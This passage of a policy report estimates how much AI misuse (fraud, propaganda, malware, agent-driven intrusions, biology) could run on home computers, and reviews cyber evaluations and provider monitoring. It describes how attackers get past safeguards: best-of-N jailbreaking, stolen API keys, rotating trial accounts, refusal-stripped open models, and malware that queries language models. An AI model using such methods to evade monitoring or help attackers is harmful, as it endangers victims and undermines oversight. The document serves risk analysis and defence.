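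Scams that depend on conversation need more computing power, but they still don't need a data centre. Suppose each victim writes once every five minutes, and each time the model reads 2,000 tokens of earlier messages and writes a 200-token reply. At the speeds measured on the RTX 5090, each reply would take about a third of a second of the card's time, so one card could keep up about 900 conversations at once. A home computer could therefore supply nearly all the text that fraud requires. Police could find out how often this happens by recording the AI programs and model files on the computers they seize.

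Impersonation depends much less on language models. In the data that Marchal and colleagues collected, 49 of the 56 entries for impersonation were audio or video. In one case a finance worker transferred $25 million after a video call on which scammers used AI to pose as several of the worker's colleagues. A language model could have written the script, but other kinds of model produced the faces and voices. Many open models for speech and images also run on gaming cards, and recorded clips can be generated slowly. Live video of several people is more demanding. A home computer could probably supply most written and recorded impersonation. The published cases rarely identify the software or the machine, so they support no firm estimate for live video. Tests of how well current open video models run on one gaming card would resolve most of that uncertainty.

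There is some direct evidence that small models can write propaganda. Sokhansanj describes a study in which Llama 2, Mistral and Microsoft's Phi-2, all much weaker than today's local models, wrote election disinformation that was indistinguishable from human writing in more than half of cases. Text that passes as human may still not persuade anyone, but other experiments he reviews found that articles by GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, persuaded readers about as well as real foreign propaganda. A Russian-backed outlet that adopted GPT-3 increased its daily output of articles 2.4 times without becoming less persuasive. One machine with an RTX 5090 could easily meet that kind of demand, since it would write a hundred 1,000-word articles, or about 133,000 tokens, in under half an hour.

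However, better text has not transformed propaganda campaigns. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes actors from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia using AI for research, writing and translation, and concludes that none of these attempts gave the campaigns breakthrough capabilities. Propagandists also need an audience and accounts that platforms don't remove, which a language model doesn't provide.

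Home computers could therefore supply nearly all the posts and articles in a typical campaign, and models were already good enough for this several years ago. In long one-to-one conversations, however, a more capable model may argue better and know more about the listener's concerns. To measure how much persuasive power a campaign loses by using local models, researchers could have local and frontier models argue the same issues with comparable groups of people.

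### Malware and the models it calls

Attackers mostly ask models for the same help as other programmers. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, they most often use models for research and troubleshooting. Local models handle short questions of this kind fairly well, and the best one tested in *Intelligence per Watt* succeeded on 71% of the questions. Those questions were not about malware, so the figure only suggests that a home computer could supply well over half of routine coding help.

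Finding new software flaws is harder. In 2026 Google's analysts identified what they believe is the first case of criminals using AI to develop a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The flaw, a mistaken assumption in the program's logic, let an attacker with a valid password get past two-factor authentication. Conventional scanning tools tend to miss such errors, but the analysts say frontier models are getting better at finding them. They do not know which model the criminals used, so the case doesn't show whether a local model would have been enough.

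Since 2025, attackers have also written malware that sends requests to a language model while running and carries out the commands or code the model returns. Because the code can differ each time, antivirus programs that look for known files may miss the malware. The table shows where the models behind five examples ran.

| Malware | What it does | Model | Where the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
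| PromptFlux | Rewrites its own code | Gemini | Google's servers |
| PromptSteal | Collects documents and system information | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Through Hugging Face, a platform for open models |
| QuietVault | Steals login credentials | AI tools the victim has already installed | Depends on those tools |
| PromptSpy | Operates an Android phone | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Google's servers |
| PromptLock | Encrypts, steals or deletes files | Open-weight models | A server the attacker chooses |

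The Russian government-backed group APT28 used the PromptSteal malware against Ukraine in June 2025. It was the first malware that Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen query a language model in a live operation. The model has 32 billion parameters and would take up about 18 GB at 4.5 bits per parameter, so it fits on a gaming graphics card. APT28 nevertheless used a hosted copy, probably with stolen access credentials, so offenders who could run a model on their own hardware don't necessarily do so.

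Malware runs on the victim's computer, where an 18 GB model file would be slow to download and hard to hide, so the program has to contact a model elsewhere. Requests to a well-known AI platform look ordinary, whereas a connection to the attacker's home would give investigators an address to trace. An attacker can avoid this problem by generating all the code at home beforehand, but the program then cannot adapt to each victim.

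PromptLock was built for the other arrangement, in which the attacker controls the model. It is almost certainly the New York University prototype described in *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025), since both are written in the programming language Go and have a model generate Lua scripts as they run. Google's analysts class PromptLock as an experimental proof of concept, and it is not evidence that criminals have adopted local models.

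The prototype carries out a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock or steal a victim's files and demand payment. A program of about 10 MB contains written instructions for the model and an interpreter to run the code the model returns. The model surveys the victim's files, picks out the sensitive ones, writes code to act on them and writes a ransom note that mentions what it found. When a piece of code fails, the program sends the error back to the model for another attempt. Raz and colleagues used no tricks to defeat the models' safeguards. The model receives only one task at a time, and most tasks look like ordinary programming, although the models refused some of them.

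Raz and colleagues give two reasons for using open models. Hosted providers block requests of this kind and suspend the accounts behind them, and anyone with ordinary hardware can run an open model without depending on another company. Both reasons are sound, but the experiment covers only part of a crime. It assumes the attacker has already got the program onto the victim's computer, and it leaves out gaining higher privileges, spreading to other machines and collecting the ransom. Because the program needs an internet connection to its model, defenders can also look for that connection.

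Malware analysts could measure the use of private models in this category better than in most others, because malware has to contain or receive the address of the model it calls. If security companies routinely published whether each sample contacted a commercial provider, a rented server or a private address, the trend would soon be visible. The count would still miss malware written beforehand with a local model.

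### Why offenders still pay for hosted models

Some criminals falsely advertise their AI services as private. The sellers of a toolkit called Xanthorox described it as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI" for producing malware and phishing messages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that Google found the toolkit ran on several commercial products, including Gemini. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that offenders keep such services running by stealing API keys, the passwords programs use to log in to hosted models.

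There is a wider trade in disguised access. By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had found attackers using software that registers accounts automatically, exploits free trials and switches to a new account when a provider closes the old one. Intermediary services hide who is making the requests. All this takes money and effort that a person satisfied with a local model would not need to spend.

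Offenders who trade in stolen accounts presumably value the better models, or the convenience, more than they fear the provider. This suggests that local models are still a second choice for a good deal of serious misuse. The evidence has a large gap, though, because investigators don't see the people who downloaded a model and were content with it.

### Break-ins run by agents

ARTEX, an open-source program that appeared in summer 2026, takes a goal in plain language and directs several AI agents to find weaknesses, break in and extract data. Its developer intended it for authorised security tests. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that criminals and other attackers have used it since at least August, and that some intrusions took under three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access. In attacks on South Korean financial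 institutions, the intruders took personal data on about 67,000 people.

ARTEX contains no language model, so the operator connects it to one, which can be a hosted frontier model such as Claude or an open-weight model. On the copies that attackers controlled, investigators mostly found Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI attributes this to the models' abilities, low price and lack of noticeable safeguards once the operator describes the work as a security test.

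DeepSeek's Flash models are open-weight, but they are not necessarily run locally. V4 Flash is too large for a gaming card and fits on a 128 GB machine only after heavy further compression. The FBI describes ARTEX as connecting to outside providers, and most attackers probably rent access to DeepSeek's models the same way honest customers do. In that case, a company receives the prompts. It may be in a country that does not cooperate with the FBI, or it may not check what its customers are doing, but these are legal and commercial obstacles that have little to do with home computers.

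Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also drew attention to open models on 24 November 2026. It had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency blamed widely available attack programs, used with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Models reached through resellers run on a provider's servers, but the open models could be running on rented servers or private machines. The notice, as Martin reports it, does not distinguish between the two.

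The same notice suggests that these attacks require only limited capability. None of the weaknesses were new, the tools offered nothing that a typical attacker could not already get, and ordinary security practice would have prevented nearly all the incidents. The agents were also easy to detect because they generated so much traffic. They did add speed, persistence and thorough searching at low cost. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

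If exploiting familiar weaknesses is enough, a less capable model may be enough too. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes cyber tests in which open-weight models trailed closed ones by only four to seven months, but the open models tested were far too large for a home computer. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* based its conclusion on a hosted agent, so it doesn't establish what a novice could do with a local one.

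The number of tokens an attack needs is easier to estimate. In one test that The Decoder describes, the UK AI Security Institute allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt to attack a simulated company network. If 77 of every 78 tokens were input, as in Qwen3.8-27B's run on the Artificial Analysis index, the model would write about 1.3 million tokens. An RTX 5090 would need between four and five hours to generate them, plus time to process any input it could not reuse. One machine could therefore sustain an attack on one target, but a hundred such attacks, one after another, would take at least 18 days.

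That limit matters because attackers gain so much from scale. ARTEX lets small groups run many intrusions at once. Anthropic analyzed how attackers use generally available models and found that orchestration, which means coordinating models and tools to carry out a larger operation, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones better than technical skill does. Running fifty agents in parallel requires rented servers, a provider or a room full of graphics cards. The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a general move from simple prompting to systems of several agents, which should increase demand for computing power.

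On this evidence, a home computer could provide the computing power for some intrusions against single, poorly protected targets, but for only a small part of the large campaigns that the FBI and the NCSC describe. This estimate is likely to rise as local models get better at long tasks. Investigators may already have data that would make it much more reliable. A captured ARTEX installation presumably contains its model's name and address, so they could count how many installations used a provider, a rented server or a computer in the same building.

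### Biological weapons

Incident records cannot show how much local models would help someone trying to make a biological weapon. Marchal and colleagues recorded no such case, and the threat reports from Google, the FBI and the NCSC discussed here concern hacking, fraud and propaganda. The lack of cases is weak evidence of safety, because attempts would be rare and the authorities might keep them secret.

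The tests still narrow the question to whether a model small enough to run on a laptop gives advice that is accurate and useful enough to make a difference. Asking a model for advice is inference, and a laptop can easily handle a few conversations, so neither training nor volume is an obstacle. Small models recall obscure facts poorly, which should make their advice less useful, although a user can supply documents. Even with good advice, the person would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. Specialised models for designing biological molecules are a separate matter.

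For now, estimates of the additional risk anywhere from almost none to serious are defensible. Controlled studies comparing people who use a local model with people who use a frontier model, or only a search engine, would narrow that range far more than additional incident reports would.

### Why nobody knows the true share

No source gives a figure for how much AI misuse happens on private machines. Providers know the most about misuse, but only on their own services. Google can study how attackers use Gemini, and OpenAI and Microsoft publish reports about abuse of their services, but none of them receives a record when somebody runs Qwen on a laptop. Sokhansanj, who argues that local AI is a serious problem for regulators, acknowledges that the evidence about its misuse is limited and relies on extrapolation from hosted models.

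Unequal detection can distort the picture enormously. If L is the number of local cases, H the number of hosted ones, and d the fraction of each that investigators detect, then

share of local cases in the records = d_L × L ÷ (d_L × L + d_H × H)

If half of all misuse were local, and investigators noticed one hosted case in ten but only one local case in two hundred, local misuse would make up about 5% of the records. These detection rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, so local misuse could be almost any share of all misuse even if it is a small share of the records.

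Examining what offenders produce doesn't help much either. Google's analysts concluded that AI had helped to write the zero-day exploit because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Those clues suggest that someone used a language model, but not where it ran. Propaganda is also hard to trace. Sokhansanj cites a report that found generative AI in 80% of the countries that held elections in 2024, but nobody identified the model except in a few cases where the creators said they had used ChatGPT.

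Counts of installed tools have other faults. By early November 2026, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet, and the FBI thinks the total is probably much higher because many others are behind firewalls. Some of the 1,600 presumably belong to legitimate testers. The attackers among them were careless enough to leave their panels exposed, and a careful attacker might be more likely both to hide the panel and to run a private model. The tool's developer took the code down in October, but copies and modified versions remained in circulation (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*).

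Even a perfect count of incidents would not measure harm, because it would count the $25 million video-call fraud the same as a website filled with machine-written travel guides. If local models wrote 95% of phishing emails but played no part in large network intrusions, they would account for a very high share of incidents but might account for only a modest share of losses. A single successful biological attack could do more harm than both the phishing and the intrusions. Regulators therefore need a separate estimate for each kind of misuse, weighted by the damage, because an overall percentage would mislead them.

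They also need to know what offenders would do without hosted models, because many who could run models locally have had no reason to. Providers regularly close abusive accounts. If police or security companies could follow the groups behind those accounts afterwards, they could see whether the groups gave up, bought stolen access, rented servers or moved to their own machines, and whether their attacks became less effective.

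## Evidence on cyberattack and biology skills in models a person can run

Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested the hacking skills of open-weight models in some detail, but most of the models they tested are far too large for a home computer. The evidence on smaller models comes largely from security companies that sell related services. There are fewer studies on biology, and the most informative ones measured people's performance with and without a model's help.

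### How far the leading open-weight models trail

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the most detailed comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. It compares two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with older closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

It first gave the models 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. Of these, 18 suited a technical person with little security training, 25 someone with one to three years' experience, 19 someone with three to ten, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models released four months before it. This was true at all four levels of difficulty,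 although the comparison at the expert level is rough because there were only eight tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier, and then stalled around step 11. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model for hacking even at release.

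AISI used GLM-5.2's results on the two tests to estimate a lag of 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI has more confidence in the four-month figure because the other test uses only a few simulated networks, and AISI can't tell whether a model stalls on them because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task. The networks are also easier than real ones, with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

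The open models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The money for a $5,000 gaming PC would buy more than 4,000 runs with DeepSeek's model, so cost is a weak reason for an attacker to use a home computer.

American tests of GLM-5.2 gave a similar result. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, rated its hacking skills as similar to those of Opus 4.6. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also shows how much the leading models had improved since Opus 4.6. One of its benchmarks, ExploitBench, tests models on 41 flaws in the software that runs web page code in the Chrome browser, with credit for each stage of building an exploit. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available credit, compared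 with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview.

The two institutes then jointly tested Kimi K3, a larger Chinese model, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model reached step 17 of the simulated network on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two most reliable models did so in six and seven. With so few runs, its true success rate could be from under 1% to about 45%. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, but Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Scores that give partial credit can therefore make an open model look closer to the frontier than it would be in an actual attack.

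Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were 6 to 7 months behind the leading models at hacking. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the underlying scores in *The Epoch Brief*, using an index that combines several cybersecurity tests, and caution that some scores come from only a few tests. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April), while the leading models had reached 171. Epoch appears to have counted back from October, whereas AISI counts between release dates. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, so AISI's method would give a lag of four or five months. This difference in method explains most of the apparent disagreement between the two organisations.

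Other estimates fall in the same range. The security research group Lyptus Research found a lag of about 5.7 months on 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot AI's newest model had matched a closed model from June on three new, better-protected networks. Moonshot released the model in October and its weights in November, so the lag was four months to the model's release and five to the release of its weights. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held", while the skills available to anyone with enough hardware had risen considerably.

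None of the leading models whose size is known fits on consumer hardware.

| Model | Result | Weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | About step 11 of 32 on AISI's network | 377 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Level with Opus 4.5 on AISI's narrow tasks | About 850 GB |
| Kimi K3 | Step 17 of 32 on average; one complete run in ten | 1,400 GB |
| GLM-5.3 | 160 on Epoch's index, against 171 for the leaders | About 350 GB |

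The figure for GLM-5.3 assumes 700 billion parameters because eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that it shares a base model of that size with GLM-5.2. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8-bit precision on rented data-centre chips, so compressing it enough to run at home would also make it weaker than the version CAISI tested.

Even large open models still can't reliably carry out a complete cyberattack. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed 3 of them at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

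### Tests of models that do fit

The best government evidence on a locally runnable model is from late 2025, when CAISI included OpenAI's gpt-oss in a comparison of hacking skills. The comparison used CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in web applications, and Cybench, a set of security puzzles from competitions.

| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.6 | 73.5 |
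| Claude Opus 4 | 66.7 | 46.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| gpt-oss | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7 | 40.0 |

CAISI lists the model as gpt-oss, probably meaning the 120-billion-parameter version, which runs on a 128 GB machine. The model beat DeepSeek V3.1, a much larger model, on both tests, and scored slightly higher than Opus 4 on the puzzles. An open-weight model that is too large for a home computer is therefore not always better at hacking than one that fits. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in the same week as gpt-oss, scored well above it on both tests.

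The most detailed test of Qwen3.8-27B comes from MindFort, a company that sells AI agents for security testing. *How Good Is Qwen 3.8 For Cybersecurity?* (Veiseh, 2026) describes three authorised tests of web applications, with the model running on a single local graphics card. MindFort used a version whose safety refusals had already been removed. GPT-5.5 checked each reported flaw by trying to reproduce it. Qwen found 45 confirmed flaws, the same number as GPT-5.5 found in its own runs.

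Veiseh classes only 9 of those flaws as high severity, 16 as medium and 20 as low, while GPT-5.5 found 19 serious ones and Claude Opus 4.8 found 38. Weighted by severity, Qwen's best run placed tenth among the twelve models then on MindFort's ranking. Veiseh explains that finding serious flaws often requires combining several weaknesses over a long session, and that a small model loses track sooner. This fits the results of other tests of local models on long tasks.

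The exact numbers are weak evidence, partly because they come from only three runs. MindFort's own software also supplied the browser, the isolated workspace and a manager that set the scope of the work. The article concludes that an open model needs a good program around it, and MindFort benefits from that conclusion because it sells such a program. Its ranking by number of flaws puts Qwen ahead of Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, although their performance on harder tests suggests the opposite. Its ranking by serious flaws is more believable because it puts Qwen behind all three.

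The security consultancy TrustedSec ran many more attempts on much simpler tasks. *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security* (McGrath, 2026) tested six self-hosted models on eight tasks in Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure web shop that people use for training. Each model tried each task 100 times, for a total of 4,800 attempts. Five of the models, including Qwen3.5-27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B, had between 24 and 32 billion parameters and would fit on a gaming card.

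Mark0, who summarised the article on DEV Community, reports success rates of up to 98.5% on single-step tasks, but says the models did worse on tasks that needed several steps. McGrath had given them only two basic tools and five to ten turns, so he calls his pass rates a lower bound. But all six models had already learned about Juice Shop in training, which probably made the tasks easier than tasks involving the same flaws on an unfamiliar site. McGrath also dropped three smaller models, with 3, 14 and 20 billion parameters, because they could not use the tools reliably. A model small enough to run on a phone would probably have failed for the same reason.

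Results on timed tests also depend on how fast the hardware runs the model. *Pentest Tests* (2026) gives each agent 15 minutes to take over a misconfigured system. The models it lists include local copies of Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters. At the speeds one user measured for two Qwen models on an RTX 3090, a mixture-of-experts model of this kind could write about 130,000 tokens in 15 minutes, while a dense 27-billion-parameter model could write only about 35,000. The mixture-of-experts model could therefore score higher on a timed test because it is faster, even if it is no better at hacking.

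Nobody in these studies tested a model of under 40 billion parameters on AISI's 32-step network. Testing Qwen3.8-27B at 4 bits would be cheap, and it would give more direct evidence of what models on home computers can do than another test of a trillion-parameter model.

### A 100-million-token attack on a home computer

AISI's token limit makes it possible to estimate how long such a run would take on one machine. Suppose the computer writes 64 tokens a second and reads 3,000. If f is the share of the tokens that the model writes, then

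time in seconds = 100,000,000 × (f ÷ 64 + (1 − f) ÷ 3,000)

Both speeds are realistic for Qwen3.8-27B on an RTX 5090.

| Share written | Time writing | Time reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9.3 hours | 9.3 hours |
| 1 token in 78 | 5.6 hours | 9.1 hours | 14.7 hours |
| 3.4% | 14.8 hours | 8.9 hours | 23.7 hours |
| 10% | 43.4 hours | 8.3 hours | 2.2 days |
| All | 18.1 days | 0 | 18.1 days |

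An agent has to write commands and read what comes back, so neither extreme can happen. Qwen3.8-27B wrote about 1 token in 78 on the Artificial Analysis index. At that ratio, the run would take about 15 hours.

AISI's costs also suggest that a local model with the same mix of input and output would finish within a day. Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens from Opus 4.6, so an $85 run can't have included more than 3.4 million of them, or 3.4% of the total. The run's average price of 85 cents per million tokens was far below Anthropic's normal $5 for input, which implies that most of the input was text the servers had already processed and saved. Software on a home computer can save processed text too. If it did so for 90% of the input, the 15-hour run would take about six and a half hours, though waiting for scans and other programs to finish would add back some of the time saved.

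Failed runs would add more time. If a local model had Kimi K3's success rate of one in ten, an attacker would need ten runs on average, or six to ten days at 15 to 24 hours each. That is slow but feasible. But the evidence so far suggests that models small enough to run on one home computer lack the skill.

### Biology

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate the most harm someone could do with the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a determined attacker might. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model search the web.

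The retrained model still did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3's biology skills below "High", the level at which it thinks a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. Compared with other open-weight models of the time, gpt-oss added at most slightly to what was possible in biology.

This biology assessment is the most relevant to home computers, because both versions of gpt-oss run on consumer hardware. It also accounts for what an owner of the weights can do, whereas CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained-in refusals intact. However, OpenAI had a commercial interest in finding the model safe to release, and the comparison is over a year old, so it can't show that newer models of the same size are equally safe.

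What a model can answer also doesn't show whether it helps anyone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. One group could use the internet and frontier models from mid-2025, and the other could use only the internet. Both groups attempted practical tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus.

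Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore makes a very large effect unlikely for novices with those models, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

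The effect was much larger for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biosecurity-related problems that involved no laboratory work. Those with models were about four times as accurate, and on some sets they did better than experts. The difference between the two studies suggests that practical skill is the harder part for a novice to acquire, and that a written test of a model will exaggerate the danger if the person still has to do the work by hand. Written advice might matter more to somebody who already has laboratory training, but neither study tested that.

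The laboratory trial used hosted models, but its results probably give a rough idea of what today's local models could do for a novice. Models small enough to run at home have matched frontier models on general benchmarks within about a year, so some should now reason nearly as well as the frontier models of mid-2025. They are likely to be worse at recalling obscure facts, and developers can weaken their recall further by leaving dangerous material out of the training text.

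Studies of refusals are less useful here because people who run a model on their own machine can remove its refusals. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, but it did not check whether the answers were right. The safety organisation SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 biology and hacking tasks, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

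### Whether a lag gives defenders time

If open-weight models reach a given level of hacking skill months after closed ones, defenders with access to the closed ones can use those months, which AISI calls preparation time, to find and fix flaws. Others think the lag only postpones the harm, because open-weight models will still gain the skills and many defenders won't be ready.

The best example of preparation is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Their head start was over by September, because GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits on its own. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64%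 and 100% of the time. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and has reason to stress the danger of its rival's model. However, the US and British tests also show open models improving quickly.

Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix, and publishing a fix can reveal to attackers where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested how quickly this could happen with the Firefox browser. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six recent releases from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, for about $1,000 of computing each. When defenders find more flaws, they publish more fixes, and each fix creates a short period of extra risk. Software makers can shorten that period by delivering fixes sooner, so this result is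 more an argument for faster updates than against looking for flaws.

How useful the lag is also depends on who is defending. A browser maker can update hundreds of millions of computers within weeks. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI points out in The Next Web's article that ransomware criminals can change tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. If a hospital needs a year to replace an old system, a lag of 4 to 7 months gives it too little warning. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, replies that open models also help defenders, and his company used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach. Papadatos thinks that benefit is overstated.

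This disagreement depends on what makes attacks succeed. If success depends on the attacker's skill relative to the defender's, a steady lag between open and closed models gives defenders a lasting advantage, because those with frontier models will always be some months ahead. If an attacker only needs to be good enough to break into a particular target, the advantage ends for that target when an open model reaches the necessary level. Kimi K3's one complete run suggests that open models reached that level for small, weakly defended networks in July 2026, only three months after the first closed models made their large advances. Well-defended organisations are probably closer to the first case, and poorly defended ones to the second.

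The evidence since then is inconclusive. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that even releasing Mythos Preview's weights in April would have sped up existing trends without causing a disaster, and that GLM-5.3's release had so far changed little. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, he wrote that he largely stood by this but was nervous about it. Polls listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found no detectable rise between June and September in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. But September was very soon after GLM-5.3's release, and a poll of individuals would miss most attacks on companies. Britain's NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

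A lag of a few months helps much less in biology. Biology has no equivalent of a software update that reaches everyone within weeks, and developing vaccines or changing how suppliers check their customers can take years. The lag is useful mainly if governments respond to a frontier model's results by starting such work at once.

There is a second delay before such models can run on home computers, and nobody has measured it for hacking. Models small enough for home computers generally trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months. If that holds for hacking, models with the skills Mythos Preview had in April 2026 would run on gaming graphics cards between October 2026 and April 2027. Qwen3.8-27B's shallow results in August make the later date more likely.

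## What usage monitoring sees, and what is lost when a model runs locally

If models as skilled at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview can run on gaming graphics cards by April 2027, people will be able to use them at home without any company checking what they ask. A hosted service can apply checks at several stages, from creating an account to withdrawing the model. Almost none of these checks apply on a private machine, but some remain on rented servers, on company servers and for models built into phones.

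### A harmful request on a hosted service

A fraudster who wants a hosted model to write emails that imitate a bank first needs an account. Providers link every request to an account, but this is a weaker check than the identity checks banks make. Anthropic asks for identity documents or biometric data only in certain circumstances, according to the provider documents that Ansari collected in May 2026. New customers also start with low limits. Anthropic's lowest tier allowed 50 requests a minute, and its highest standard tier allowed 4,000.

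The model may refuse the request, and separate programs called classifiers check prompts and answers for prohibited content. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers alongside reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which recognises copies of known files. Anthropic can stop an answer partway through.

If a harmful request gets past a provider's safeguards, the provider usually still has a copy of the exchange. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for customers who connect their own software to its models, by default for up to 30 days. These logs can include prompts, answers and classifier results. When Anthropic's systems flag a consumer's chat as a violation, Anthropic may keep the chat for two years and the chat's safety scores for seven.

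Stored requests allow the provider to find patterns that no single request reveals. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone tries hundreds of slightly different wordings of the same request until one succeeds. If each variation independently has a probability p of getting past the safeguards, then for n variations

probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

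If each variation of a request has a 1% chance of getting through, a user who tries 300 variations has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, even though a system that judges each request separately would block about 297 of them. Comparing the requests would reveal hundreds of near-identical blocked requests from one account.

People then review some of what the software flags. At OpenAI, trained reviewers check the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). They can close the account, ban the person's other accounts and try to block new ones, and the user can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police if a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. The bank fraudster would therefore probably lose his account without OpenAI calling the police. Investigators could still ask for his data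 later, since OpenAI discloses user data in response to valid legal process, and in emergencies that threaten death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026).

Finally, the provider can choose not to offer a hosted model widely. Anthropic, for example, gives only approved partners access to its Mythos models. The provider can also restrict or withdraw a model for everyone if it turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought.

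### Customers whose prompts the provider does not keep

Monitoring of hosted models has long had an exception for businesses with zero data retention agreements, under which the provider deletes prompts and answers after processing them. Classifiers still check each request, but the provider has no stored text to search for patterns.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring that conversations with its most capable models be retained for 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the rule applies on every platform that offers these models, including the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. By default, no employee can read the retained conversations. Approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

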